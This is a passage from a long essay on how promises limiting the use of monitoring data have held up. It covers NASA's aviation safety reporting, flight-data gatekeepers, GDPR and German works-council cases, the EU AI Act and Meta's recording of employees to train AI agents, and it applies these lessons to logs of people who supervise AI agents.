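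The FAA stated in 2021 that nobody had ever breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management. Outsiders can't easily check this, because NASA no longer has the names. But a pilot whom the FAA punished over a confidential report would have good reason to complain, and a union to publicise the complaint.

### The regulator tries to take back its leniency

The original waiver was more generous, because one prompt report protected everyone involved in the incident, including people who had not written it. In March 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, announced that he would abolish the waiver but keep the reports anonymous. He said the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and that the waiver had prevented another 116. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to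 a violation.

Bond had a point, because pilots could escape a penalty even for violations that others had seen. But John Burton, the congressman whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, examined the blocked cases and found that the FAA had caused many of its own difficulties. In about 28 percent of the cases, it had failed to ask NASA about a report within the 45 days allowed. Another 40 percent involved faults in the FAA's equipment or procedures.

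After Burton's subcommittee held a hearing, Bond agreed to a compromise with the system's advisory group, which included representatives of pilots, controllers and airlines. The compromise kept the waiver, but only for the person who filed the report and could prove it. It also let the FAA complete its investigation and record a violation. In return, the ban on using the reports themselves, which had previously existed only in agreements and guidance, became part of the federal aviation regulations.

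Swedish governments also changed their rules lawfully, and each change left people with less protection. In 1979 the FAA reduced its leniency but made its promise about the records harder to break. Eisenbraun worried that fewer people would report, but *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*, a paper from the late 1990s, records a rise from about 3,000 to 32,000 reports a year since the scheme began. Growing air traffic and better publicity presumably contributed, so the rise doesn't prove that pilots cared little about the waiver, but it fits Reynard's view that the ban on use matters more.

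### Flight data and the union gatekeeper

Many airlines also analyse data from ordinary flights, whether or not anyone reports a problem. A recorder may store more than 2,000 measurements, such as speed, altitude and the angle of the wings, typically once a second. Every few days the airline retrieves the data, and software searches for unusual events, such as a bank of more than 45 degrees or a descent faster than 1,000 feet per minute on approach.

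The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), its guidance on these programmes, describes how airlines keep crews' names out of the analysis. The software hides any data that would identify the crew. One person, the gatekeeper, can for a limited time link a flight to its pilots. The pilots' union typically chooses a working captain for this role.

Suppose the software detects a bank of 60 degrees. The airline's analysts can see what the aircraft did but not who was flying. If they want an explanation, the gatekeeper has to approve contact with the crew and is normally the one who calls them. The pilots might say they were avoiding another aircraft. The airline can then learn why the event happened without finding out who the pilots were.

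The gatekeeper is one answer to the recursive oversight problem. The gatekeeper still has access to the names, but is a colleague who answers to the pilots. The risk is that a gatekeeper will protect a dangerous pilot out of loyalty. Gatekeepers have a personal reason not to do this, because they fly with the same colleagues, but management has little means of checking.

The FAA receives only aggregated figures, such as the average rate of descent at one airport for each type of aircraft. It loses less from this limit than one might expect because, according to the FAA, aggregates have been more useful than detailed data from a single flight for finding the causes of recurring problems.

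Airlines and pilots' associations threatened to leave these programmes unless the FAA wrote its limit on using the data into law. In 2000 the FAA proposed a rule that banned punitive use of the data but allowed "remedial" enforcement. The airlines and associations replied that this exception would destroy the programme's purpose, according to the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), which announced the final rule. Congress had also told the FAA to protect the data. The FAA dropped the exception. The resulting regulation, 14 CFR 13.401, bars it from using data from an approved programme against an airline or its employees, except over criminal or deliberate acts.

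The FAA kept some influence. It can withdraw approval from an airline that ignores problems in its data, which ends the protection for data collected afterwards. It can also use the aggregated trends to decide where to send inspectors, and it can punish violations that those inspectors see for themselves.

But the regulation limits only the FAA. Limits on how the airline uses its own data come mostly from its agreement with the union, and the FAA says in its guidance only that such an agreement may be necessary. Pilots without a union have much less protection. An employer with agent logs is in the airline's position, not the regulator's, so the union agreement is a more relevant precedent than the regulation.

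The arrangement has kept the pilots' support. FAA's *Supporting Statement A*, a 2026 filing, counts 57 operators with such programmes, up from 12 in 2001. In March 2026 the Air Line Pilots Association, which represents more than 80,000 pilots, wrote to the FAA to support continued collection of the information (ALPA, 2026). A union is unlikely to support collecting data about its members if it expects employers to use the data against them.

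The U.S. Code also protects safety reports and flight data from public disclosure. This makes pilots more willing to take part, but it rules out the kind of public-records requests that exposed misuse of Flock's cameras.

### Voice recordings in court

Cockpit voice recordings are harder to make anonymous, because colleagues and relatives will recognise the voices. They may also include a crew's last words. FAA regulations have long barred the agency from using these recordings to fine pilots or act against their licences, but after a crash, demands for the recordings usually come from people suing the airline.

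*49 U.S.C. § 1154* bars parties to a lawsuit from obtaining a cockpit recording through discovery, the procedure by which each side can demand evidence from the other. However, a judge can review unpublished parts of the transcript in private and decide whether to release them. The judge can also release the recording itself if a party needs it for a fair trial, but must then issue an order limiting its use to the court case.

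Courts do use these exceptions. In *United States v. Zacarias Moussaoui*, the prosecution of a man accused of conspiring in the attacks of 11 September 2001, a federal judge in the Eastern District of Virginia let prosecutors play the jury the recording from the hijacked Flight 93. The prosecutors also asked her to seal the recording and transcripts afterwards. The access was compelled, but Congress had provided for this kind of access in advance, so pilots can know about the exception before they fly.

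The same statute covers cockpit video. The NTSB wanted airlines to fit crash-protected cameras to existing airliners by January 2005, arguing that the technology had become practical and affordable. According to Rapoport Law (2023), the FAA failed to issue the necessary technical standard in time. Legal protection for the video was evidently not enough to get the cameras installed.

### When the employer received the reports

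In the 1990s, airlines began running their own reporting schemes, called Aviation Safety Action Programs (ASAPs). An employee reports a mistake to the airline, and a committee of airline, union and FAA representatives reviews the report. The FAA limits the penalties it will impose. Because the airline knows its routes and training, it can often fix a problem faster than a national system could.

In about 2002, NASA warned that employees might not be frank about their mistakes under these schemes, and that companies might be tempted to suppress information that made them look bad. NASA had an obvious interest in praising its own reporting model, but events soon supported the first warning.

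Delta halted its pilots' reporting programme in November 2006 after disagreements with their union. American Airlines, which had started the first such programme 14 years earlier, suspended its own in October 2008. NBC DFW reports that the pilots' union accused American of using the programme to discipline captains for inadvertent lapses. *Three airlines drop self-reporting safety program* reports that the union's safety chief blamed a lack of trust, while American's flight safety manager said the company wanted to renew the programme. Defense Daily's *Air Safety Program on the Skids* reports that Comair and US Airways also left.

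Distrust may not be the whole explanation. Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Regrets American Airlines' Safety Program Demise* (2008) notes that the scheme ended during contract negotiations and criticises both sides for letting it happen. The union may have been using the scheme as leverage, which it could do only because the airline and the regulator valued the reports. The same leverage gives pilots a way to enforce the limit.

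Delta and its pilots restored their scheme by agreement in February 2009, and the FAA urged American and US Airways to follow (ISHN's *Delta rejoins Aviation Safety Action Program* (2009)). Similar disputes continued elsewhere, and Comair's mechanics withdrew from their scheme in 2010, saying they no longer believed anyone would run it by the rules (AIN's *Comair Mechanics Pull Out of FAA Safety Program* (2010)).

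The following year an Air Wisconsin crew accidentally entered restricted airspace over Washington. The union said the airline forced the first officer to resign, and it then withdrew all the airline's pilots from the programme. AIN's *Air Wisconsin Pilots Opt Out of Asap* (2011) reports that union leaders were still waiting for the company to explain its decision. L in the inequality was large and came quickly, because the airline lost all its pilots' reports after acting against one of them.

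NASA's system kept running throughout these disputes. It served the same profession and made a similar promise. Unlike the airline, which controlled its employees' careers, NASA could not dismiss anyone, and it soon no longer knew who had written each report.

### Did the reports make flying safer?

NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 safety alerts, according to its *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). It generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month. NASA also says the reports contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity during critical phases of flight.

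Some benefits of confidential reporting are easy to trace. One night in the 1970s, a controller cleared a pilot approaching Las Vegas to descend to 3,500 feet in an area where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. The pilot reported it. His was the second such report, so NASA warned the FAA, which changed the procedure. Neither pilot had crashed, so no accident investigation would have revealed the problem.

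There is good evidence that the system fixed particular hazards, but its effect on the accident rate is much less certain because the evidence is mostly indirect. NASA calls the number of accidents prevented unknowable, and the FAA says almost the same of flight-data monitoring. Reports are not a representative sample of what goes wrong, so a rise in reports may only mean that more people are reporting. In 1979 the FAA's regional directors unanimously said they had learned nothing significant from the system. They were defending Bond's proposal, but it would be hard to prove them wrong from accident statistics alone.

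### What carries over to people who supervise AI agents

Pilots have a stronger safety reason to report problems than programmers do, because they share the danger with their passengers. A captain who doesn't report a misleading runway sign may later be misled by it. A programmer whose agent deletes a customer's database is in no physical danger, and may reasonably think that silence is safer. Their employers' interests differ too. A crash can ruin an airline, so it gains more from learning about mistakes than from punishing them. A firm whose agents write routine software may find the logs more useful for staff appraisals than for safety. Hospitals or power companies that use agents would have interests closer to an airline's.

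The threat to stop reporting only partly works for people who supervise AI agents. They can refuse to explain why they approved a harmful command, or do some of their work with tools that their employer doesn't log. But the software records their approvals whether or not they cooperate. Agent logs are therefore more like flight data than written reports, and the limit on how flight data is used depended on pilots' ability to bargain collectively. Many people who supervise agents have no union, although works councils give some European employees a comparable voice.

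A neutral body to hold the reports is easier to copy. NASA already runs a similar system for railways, and American health care, firefighting and cybersecurity have developed their own. A body with no power to punish could collect accounts of near misses with AI agents from many companies, return the identity strips to the reporters and warn everyone about a recurring fault. But employers could still read their own logs. If an anonymous report described an unusual deletion, the employer could search its logs for that command and find out who wrote the report within minutes.

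A gatekeeper would deal with that problem more directly. Managers and analysts would see that somebody had approved a destructive command, but only a colleague chosen by the staff could find out who. For this to work, the employer would have to remove email addresses and other identifiers before the logs reached anyone else, and keep no second copy that its managers could search.

It would also have to decide in advance what counts as an accident. Aviation's protections are weakest after serious harm, and an employer would probably want the same exception for a wiped customer database. Staff could accept that if they knew beforehand, but they would have no protection in the case that would probably worry them most.

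## European workplace law: fines, works councils and evidence in court

American pilots had to bargain for limits on how airlines used their flight data, but in the European Union a general law, the GDPR, covers employers' monitoring outputs whether or not the staff have a union. For serious breaches, regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In Germany, an elected works council can also delay new monitoring technology. These rules have worked best against employers that collect or keep too much data, and have been much less effective at keeping monitoring outputs that show an employee cheating out of court.

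### Amazon's warehouse scanners

Amazon France Logistique runs Amazon's large warehouses in France, where each worker uses a handheld scanner to record items as they are shelved, picked or packed. The company turned the scans into indicators of each worker's work quality, productivity and inactivity, according to *Employee monitoring* (2024), an account of the case by CNIL, the French data-protection regulator. Quality alone had 43 indicators, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*. A supervisor could see the time of each scan, the worker's latest error and any interruption.

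Amazon used this data to manage stock, move workers between tasks, plan shifts and appraise staff every week. CNIL accepted all these purposes, including appraisal, but asked how much data each one needed. To help a struggling worker or move her to a busier task, a supervisor can use real-time data and perhaps weekly totals, and CNIL saw no need for every detail of the past month. It also thought weekly statistics for each person were enough for appraisal and training.

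In December 2023 the CNIL fined the company €32 million. It objected to three of the indicators and to the company storing all the indicators for 31 days. On 23 December 2025 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, cut the fine to €15 million, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of national rulings, *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026).

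| What Amazon did | CNIL, 2023 | Conseil d'État, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged an item shelved less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one | Unlawful | Lawful, because it detects handling errors and sets no pace |
| Flagged a scanner left idle for ten minutes or more | Unlawful | Lawful, because it ignores shorter pauses |
| Flagged interruptions of one to ten minutes | Unlawful | Lawful, because it only covers the time around scheduled breaks |
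| Kept all indicators for 31 days | Unlawful | Unlawful |

CNIL feared that workers might have to justify every pause, however short. The court looked at when each indicator was triggered and judged them less intrusive than CNIL had, according to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring*. SecurityWeek reports that after the original decision, Amazon said it would switch off the speed signal and lengthen the idle-time threshold from 10 to 30 minutes. Since the court has cleared both indicators, Amazon could presumably restore them.

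The finding on storage survived because the GDPR puts the burden of proof on the holder of the data. Amazon had to show why it needed each indicator for 31 days, and it couldn't. This makes a limit on storage much easier to enforce than a limit on use. To prove misuse, an inspector has to find out what a manager did with a worker's record, but anyone with access to the database can see how far back it goes, so p in the earlier inequality is higher for a breach of a storage limit.

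Misuse of video recordings can be hard to prove. CNIL found that several people shared one account, with a weak password, for Amazon's video software, so it was difficult to trace who had watched what. Amazon did not contest that finding.

Enforcement was also slow. CNIL inspected the warehouses in November 2019, after press reports about them, and the appeal ended six years later. A manager deciding how to use a worker's scan data is unlikely to worry much about a fine that far off.

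### Notes that became personnel files

An employer can build a monitoring system without buying monitoring software. In October 2020 Hamburg's data-protection regulator fined the clothing retailer H&M about €35 million over a service centre in Nuremberg. Managers there had held friendly talks with employees returning from holiday or sick leave and written down what they heard, including symptoms and diagnoses. Some also noted family problems and religious beliefs mentioned in casual conversation. Up to 50 managers could read parts of these notes, and the company combined the notes with performance data to make decisions about people's jobs.

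Employees thought they were having a chat, so they had no reason to ask what the notes were for. They found out in 2019 because a configuration error briefly made the files visible throughout the company. Without that accident, there might have been no fine, let alone a large one.

A public employer can sometimes lawfully put sensitive information in a personnel file. In *Darashev*, summarised in ACA-Europe's *Monthly case law digest June 2026* (2026), Bulgaria's interior ministry had recorded in a police officer's file that he was a suspect in a robbery inquiry. The inquiry had been suspended without charges against him, but he said the ministry had refused to promote him because of it. The EU's Court of Justice held that national law could justify keeping the information if the law was clear, foreseeable and proportionate. The officer could demand its deletion once the ministry had kept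 it longer than its legal duty required.

So an employer can use a fact from a criminal investigation in a promotion decision without breaching the GDPR, as long as a suitable law provides for it. The officer's protection then depends mainly on how long the employer may keep the file.

### What a German works council can block

Under section 87(1) no. 6 of Germany's Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the works council's agreement to introduce or use technical devices for monitoring employees' behaviour or performance, so the council has a say before any data exist. The rule covers any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer's purpose. Heuking's *CJEU on the GDPR in Court Proceedings* (2026), a German law firm's guide for employers, lists log-file evaluations, monitoring tools and collaboration systems as examples. An employer that logs its AI agents purely for security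 would therefore almost certainly need the council's agreement.

The council can't block a system forever, even though this right is usually called a veto. If the council and the employer can't agree, either can go to a conciliation board, which has members from both sides and a neutral chair, and whose decision is binding. Arbeit und Arbeitsrecht's *Krankheitsbedingte Kündigung und Angebot eines bEM* (2022) describes a site with 388 employees where thieves had taken spirits worth more than €50,000. Talks about cameras failed, so the board set the terms, allowing cameras indoors and outdoors for the purpose of protecting the employer's property.

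Works councils typically ask for a clause that bars the employer from using the system to check performance or behaviour. One foundry's 2007 agreement on electronic attendance records barred the evaluation of data relating to individuals. Other rules list the permitted uses. In a casino case reproduced by Omnilex (2012), the rules let supervisors consult recordings to settle disputed bets and investigate stolen chips.

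The timing of these negotiations helps with the commitment problem, because the council bargains while the employer still wants something from it and is still there to complain about breaches once the system is running. But employees only have this protection if they have elected a council, and a clause agreed in advance still has to hold when the data show something serious.

### When the employer brings the data to court

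When an employee challenges a dismissal for misconduct in a German labour court, the employer generally has to prove the misconduct. If the court refuses to consider improperly obtained data, the employer gains little by looking at them. An exclusion rule therefore lowers G in the inequality, whereas a fine raises L.

In 2017 the Federal Labour Court applied such a rule to a keylogger, a program that records everything a person types. An employer had installed one on a web developer's computer, and the program also took regular screenshots. They showed him doing private work in office hours, and the employer dismissed him. The court excluded the evidence because the employer had no concrete suspicion against him when it installed the program. According to slides from Universität Göttingen, the court restated in 2019 that covert monitoring requires a factual suspicion of a crime or serious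 breach of duty, but that an employer may use some open, preventive measures without one.

Before a 2022 ruling in Lower Saxony, German courts were very reluctant to bar evidence in dismissal cases, according to Loschelder's *Täterschutz durch Datenschutz* (2022), a law firm's commentary.

That ruling was one of several about the foundry. A team spokesman had signed up for an overtime shift on 2 June 2018 and entered the site with his card. After an anonymous tip, the employer checked recordings from a clearly visible camera at the gate. It said they showed him leaving before the shift began, and dismissed him in October 2019, accusing him of claiming pay for work he had not done. He said he had worked the shift.

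The regional labour court ruled for the employees. According to the summary in Betriebs-Berater (2022), it held in a parallel case that employees could expect the employer to view only footage less than 96 hours old, and it barred footage more than a year old. In the spokesman's case, it also refused to consider the attendance records because of the clause in the 2007 agreement.

In June 2023 the Federal Labour Court overturned that decision. Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Offene Videoüberwachung* (2023), the text of its judgment, gives three main reasons:

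- Even if the employer had broken data-protection law, a court could still use the recording to decide a legal claim.
- The spokesman knew about the camera, which filmed people only briefly as they passed. If he had deliberately cheated in front of it, his privacy did not require the court to ignore the footage.
- An employer and a works council have no power to restrict what a court may hear. Only the legislature can do that.

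The court added that nobody can waive in advance the right to dismiss an employee immediately for a serious reason, and that a ban on the best evidence would come close to waiving it. It summed up its view of privacy claims by wrongdoers as "Datenschutz ist kein Tatenschutz", roughly "data protection does not protect misdeeds".

Under the judgment, a court might still exclude evidence from openly installed cameras in toilets or changing rooms, or from constant surveillance that employees can't escape. It might also exclude evidence if the employer had led employees to believe that it would not record deliberate breaches. In this case, the court did not decide whether the spokesman had cheated, and sent the case back to the regional court. In February 2024, the Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear a complaint against the ruling.

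Lower Saxony's regional labour court was not satisfied, and in May 2024 it asked the EU's Court of Justice, in a different dispute, how far the GDPR restricts the use of unlawfully obtained evidence. Its *Jahresgeschäftsbericht 2024* (Landesarbeitsgericht Niedersachsen, 2025) lists the questions, including whether an employer needs some interest beyond proving its case.

The dispute involved NTH Haustechnik, a heating firm that used a former employee's password to log in to her private eBay account. The firm found that she had sold goods that it said were its own. In June 2026 the EU court ruled that the GDPR does not stop a national court from using evidence obtained in breach of the regulation, even if the party's only interest is proving its case. But the national court must check that the data are limited to what is necessary before passing them on.

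datenrecht.ch's *EuGH Rs. C-484/24 i.S. NTH Haustechnik* points out that the EU court rejected part of the Federal Labour Court's reasoning. The GDPR's exception for legal claims only limits a person's right to have data deleted, so a court needs another legal basis for using them. That makes little difference to an employee, because the EU court found one in a judge's duty to consider the evidence.

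National law can still be stricter. Meyer-Köring (2025), another law firm, describes a case in which a regional labour court refused to consider WhatsApp messages that an employer had read unlawfully, even though nobody disputed their content. The employee still lost, because other evidence was enough to justify the dismissal.

### An agreement, a log and a theft

Suppose a German mail-order firm lets its customer-service staff use an AI agent to issue refunds. Under its works agreement, the firm may use the agent's logs only for security, not to assess anyone's behaviour. The accounts department finds €9,000 in unexplained refunds. A manager searches the logs by employee name and finds that one employee told the agent to send the money to his own bank account. The firm dismisses him and sues for the money.

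He objects that the firm has broken the agreement. The firm might reply that theft through the agent is a security matter. Even if the judge agreed with him, the breach would not keep the logs out of court under the 2023 ruling.

1. The judge would ask whether the logging was open. It was, since the works agreement described it, so this is unlike the keylogger case.
2. The judge would then ask what kind of misconduct the logs were meant to prove. The employee is accused of deliberately stealing from the firm, which is the kind of case in which the Federal Labour Court was least willing to exclude evidence.
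3. He could argue that the monitoring was a grave intrusion in itself. The foundry's camera filmed workers for a few seconds at a gate, while the agent's log might contain everything he typed all day. This is probably his best argument, though the firm could reply that it logged only his work with the agent.
4. He could also argue that the agreement lulled him into a false sense of security. The foundry's employees had a similar clause, and the court held that it gave them no justified expectation of getting away with faking their working hours.
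5. The judge would therefore very likely admit the logs, and he would lose both the job and the money.

Even if the firm had never consulted the works council, that would probably not help the employee. The Federal Labour Court held that a breach of the council's rights does not exclude otherwise admissible evidence.

The regulator could still fine the firm, and the works council could seek a court order to stop further searches. The employee could claim damages, but would have to prove harm. According to a summary by the Court of Justice of the European Union, Denmark's Supreme Court refused compensation in December 2025 to people whose data were on a stolen municipal laptop, because they had not shown that anyone had looked at the data or that they had suffered as a result. An unlawful search is a different kind of breach, but an employee whose main loss is a job he forfeited by stealing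 would probably still have trouble claiming much.

If the logs show only that he was slow, or that he approved refunds without reading them, he would have a better chance of keeping the logs out of court, because the 2023 ruling was about deliberate misconduct. No ruling guarantees this, though. The clause is therefore of little use to someone accused of a deliberate offence and most useful against performance reviews, which probably affect far more employees than theft cases do.

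A works council that wants more certainty could negotiate over what data the employer stores and for how long. If the foundry had deleted its footage after 96 hours, an anonymous tip that arrived later could not have led the employer to any recording. A mail-order firm that kept only the amount and destination of each refund could still have traced the €9,000, but it would have had no transcript to use against a slow employee.

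### A rule for security logs

Germany's old data-protection act had a rule for this kind of record. Anyone who stored personal data solely for data-protection checks, backups or the proper running of a computer system could use it only for those purposes. The act that replaced it when the GDPR took effect in 2018 dropped the rule for private employers. They must now apply the GDPR's more flexible test of whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one.

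The old rule did not mention evidence in court, so it might not have protected the thief. But the Federal Labour Court objected to private parties trying to bind judges, and parliament is free to bind them. The German toll act bars the use or seizure of toll data under any other law. A similar provision for security logs would be much harder to get around than a works agreement.

Such a statute could still conflict with EU law. The Federal Labour Court doubted that the GDPR allows an absolute ban on using data about deliberate misconduct without weighing the individual case. But the EU court confirmed in *NTH Haustechnik* that, as EU law stands, national law decides which evidence is admissible. Parliament would therefore have a reasonable argument for a narrow ban, if it accepted that some employees who steal would keep their jobs.

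### Why admit the evidence?

The case for letting courts see evidence of serious wrongdoing is strong. An employer who dismisses someone for theft has to prove it, and a log may be the only reliable record. If the judge must ignore the log, the court may order the firm to take back someone who stole from it and pay his wages for the time he was away. The victim may also be a colleague, for instance if the logs contain threats or sexual harassment. The employer also has a right to a fair trial, and regulators can punish an unlawful search separately.

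An employer doesn't know who is guilty before it looks, so to find one thief it might search the logs of 200 people and read the private remarks of the other 199. The Federal Labour Court answered that an employer who brings irrelevant footage to court will lose the case and may owe damages. That protects the employee who is sued, but not colleagues whose records the employer read and put aside, because they will probably never learn about the search.

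A better way to protect them is to restrict the search and admit as evidence what a proper search finds. German law already requires an employer to have documented facts supporting a suspicion before it processes an employee's data to uncover a crime. Heuking advises firms to record the reason for an investigation, the search terms and the people with access, and to involve two people. If a works council could inspect those records, the 199 would have some protection, and the thief would not be shielded from a proper search. But a firm that skips these steps can still use what it finds, so it may follow them only if it expects the council or the regulator to check.

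### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires some employers to keep logs and to limit them. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used to hire, promote or dismiss people, to assign tasks based on their behaviour, or to monitor and evaluate their performance. Under the act as adopted, such a system must be able to record events automatically. An employer that uses one must keep any logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. It must also inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using the system.

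These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives the same date.

If an employer had another AI model read a coding agent's transcripts and rate each programmer's expertise, the rating system would very likely be high-risk under the EU AI Act. Logging its user's actions does not by itself make the coding agent high-risk. The employer would have to tell the programmers about the rating system, whereas H&M's employees were not told they were being monitored. But the act does not require the programmers' consent, and it does not limit the resulting logs to safety purposes.

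The six-month minimum does not directly contradict the French ruling against 31 days of storage. The minimum applies to records of how an AI system operated, which help trace faults, whereas Amazon's indicators measured people. But when a system rates employees, records of its operation will often also be records of the employees. Webber, in *Managing agents in the age of agentic AI*, recommends that firms delete the data their agents use as soon as it has served its purpose, and document a legal justification for keeping anything longer. From December 2027, the AI Act will give some employers such a justification. During those six months, an employee's protection will depend on the GDPR's purpose rule and whatever the works council has negotiated.

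## Meta's recording of employees' computer use to train AI agents

In April 2026 Meta told its US staff that software would record how they used their work computers. Meta wanted the recordings to train AI agents and promised to use them for nothing else. Two months later it suspended the programme because people throughout the company could open the data. In July, 26 employees whom Meta had chosen for layoffs sued, alleging that the company had used keystroke and activity data to help pick them. Nobody has proved that Meta used any monitoring data to choose whom to lay off.

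### What Meta recorded and what it promised

Meta called the programme the Model Capability Initiative (MCI). It captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots on a list of approved apps and websites, according to *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026). Meta's models were poor at simple actions such as choosing from a dropdown menu or using a keyboard shortcut. AI companies have huge amounts of text to train on but few records of people doing office work on a computer, which employees could supply just by doing their jobs.

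A Meta spokesperson told Fortune that the company had safeguards for sensitive content and would not use the data for any other purpose. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that Meta specifically promised not to use the data in performance reviews.

Employees asked how Meta would keep these promises and learned little. When one asked what kind of privacy review the project had been through, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, replied, "the usual kind?" He told people worried about personal email that Gmail was on the approved list, so they might prefer not to open it at work. He also said nobody could opt out on a company laptop.

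The bundling problem was severe in these recordings. Suppose an employee applies for medical leave through an online form. Training an agent to fill in forms requires a record of which menus she opened and where she clicked, but a screenshot would also show why she needs the leave. Meta's staff worried about passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026).

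Some employees also feared that the data would help Meta build systems to replace them. The use limit did not protect against this, because training such systems was Meta's stated purpose for collecting the data. Bosworth had written of a future in which agents "primarily do the work" and employees direct and review them.

In the same week, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. In most of the earlier cases, the temptation to break a promise came months or years after the promise. Meta told staff that it would record them just as it was about to decide whom to dismiss, so G in the earlier inequality may have been large from the first day. Employees had good reason to doubt the promise even if Meta intended to keep it.

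Meta did not run the programme in Europe, which Platformer attributes to European privacy law and worker protections. In Germany, a works council could also have delayed the software.

### A petition, a pause button and an open database

More than 1,000 employees signed a petition against the programme, and the number later passed 1,800. As a concession, Meta began letting staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption in early June, according to an internal memo seen by the BBC and cited in Toohey (2026), *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*. Hale (2026), in *We have heard your concerns*, thought it unlikely that Meta would grant every request for a permanent exemption.

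The pause button let employees stop the recording before they opened something private, such as a tax return. It was less useful when private information appeared unexpectedly, such as in a colleague's message about a miscarriage. It also did not affect the recordings Meta had made since April. The petitioners still wanted Meta to scrap the programme "entirely, immediately, forever".

Meta halted the recording altogether on 22 June, Washenko (2026) reported that day in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*. A Meta engineer had discovered that people across the company could access data from the programme, including private conversations. The plaintiffs in the later lawsuit say the exposed data also included information about employees' performance.

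Meta added a pause button in response to the petition, but stopped the programme only when the data were exposed. If 8,000 people were a tenth of the workforce, about 2 percent of Meta's employees had signed, though the share must have been higher among the US staff it recorded. Those staff could complain but had no way to withhold their data, whereas pilots can stop filing safety reports. Once the data were open to everyone, Meta had its own reasons to act, since the screenshots presumably also showed plenty of confidential company business.

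By mid-September the programme was still suspended but not cancelled. Meta indicated that taking part would be optional if the programme returned. It had not explained how it had used the data or whether it had trained any models on them.

Making the programme optional would be an improvement, because employees could refuse to supply data they didn't trust Meta with. But employees who have just watched a tenth of the company lose their jobs might hesitate to refuse. They would feel freer to do so if Meta hid the list of participants from managers.

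### Was the open database a secondary use?

The exposure broke Meta's assurance that it had safeguards for sensitive content, but it does not show that Meta used the data for anything except training. Employees being able to open their colleagues' recordings is a security failure. Secondary use would mean using the recordings for another purpose, such as a manager deciding whom to dismiss.

Open access makes secondary use much easier, though. Normally, a manager who wanted someone's recordings would have to ask the team that held them, and that team could refuse or report the request. If she can open them herself, C in the inequality is close to zero. The chance of detection is also low unless the system records who opened what. An access log would be the best evidence of whether any manager looked, if Meta kept one that covered every way into the data.

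Meta could have reduced both risks by removing names before storing the data and restricting access to a few engineers. Training an agent to use a dropdown menu does not require knowing which employee used it, whereas an employer that logs agents for security usually has to keep the names. Removing names would not have been enough by itself, since a screenshot of an inbox identifies its owner, but it would have made it much harder to compile a productivity score for each employee.

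### What the 26 employees allege

The employees filed their complaint on 13 July in the federal court for the Northern District of California. According to Ortutay and Olson (2026), in *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers*, all 26 had taken medical, parental or other protected leave, and had requested or received an accommodation for a disability. They allege that Meta used a "constellation" of systems to score and rank staff for the layoffs. Sellers (2026), in *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*, lists them:

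- Metamate, Meta's internal AI assistant
- "second brain" agents trained on employees' own messages and documents
- productivity scores drawn from keystrokes, mouse activity, screen content, browser history, messages and email
- dashboards of how many tokens each employee used (tokens are the small pieces of text that an AI model reads and writes, so the count shows roughly how much someone used AI)
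- performance-review tools that used AI

The complaint refers to both MCI and other monitoring. Human Resources Director's *Meta sued for AI-driven layoffs targeting employees on protected leave* reports that the plaintiffs describe a workforce-wide monitoring programme, which Meta "later announced" internally as the Model Capability Initiative. They allege that it captured much more than Meta had said, including browser history, email and, in some cases, voice, video and location. The token dashboards and review tools are separate systems, and Meta's promise about MCI did not cover them.

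Meta broke its promise about MCI if it used the recordings to choose people. If it instead relied on token counts and ratings from other systems, it kept that promise but may still have treated people unlawfully. Employees who heard that Meta would not use their keystrokes in performance reviews might easily have assumed that their AI usage was off limits too.

The dates make the second possibility somewhat more likely. Press reports of the programme appeared on 21 April, and Meta carried out the layoffs on 20 May. The plaintiffs' wording implies that the recording began before Meta announced it, and Business Standard reports that Meta launched the programme inside its AI unit earlier in the year. But if recording began around April for most employees, Meta had only a few weeks of recordings to use. The plaintiffs took leave within the previous 24 months, according to The Next Web's *Meta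 sued by 26 employees who say its AI systems targeted workers*. A few weeks of keystrokes would reveal little about the effect of leave taken a year earlier, but performance ratings and long-running usage counts could reflect it.

Such scores could hurt people who took leave. Suppose a company ranks two engineers by their average recorded activity over 26 weeks. Both record 30 hours in each week they work, but one spends 13 of the weeks on parental leave. Her average is 15 hours, so she looks half as productive as her colleague. Dividing by the weeks she worked would raise her average to 30. The plaintiffs allege that Meta made no adjustment for leave.

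Some of their allegations have little to do with AI. One plaintiff says his manager warned him that applying for leave "will definitely" lead to dismissal, offered him a favourable performance letter if he dropped the application, and refused to put the threat in writing. If true, this is strong evidence of unlawful treatment, but the manager did not need a productivity score to do it.

### Meta's denial

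Meta says the claims have no merit and that people, not AI, made the decisions. In a sworn declaration, Linh Doan, a human-resources director, listed the criteria as job level, past performance ratings, tenure, location, job function, specialised skills and the efficiency of reporting structures. She said that Meta had selected none of the plaintiffs because of leave or disability.

Doan's list does not include keystrokes or token counts, so Doan's declaration is more than a denial that a machine made the final choice. But the list does include past performance ratings, and the plaintiffs say Meta based its reviews partly on how far employees had adopted AI, according to Carrier Management (2026). If they are right, AI-usage figures could have affected the layoffs through those ratings, even if managers made every decision and none of them consulted a dashboard in May.

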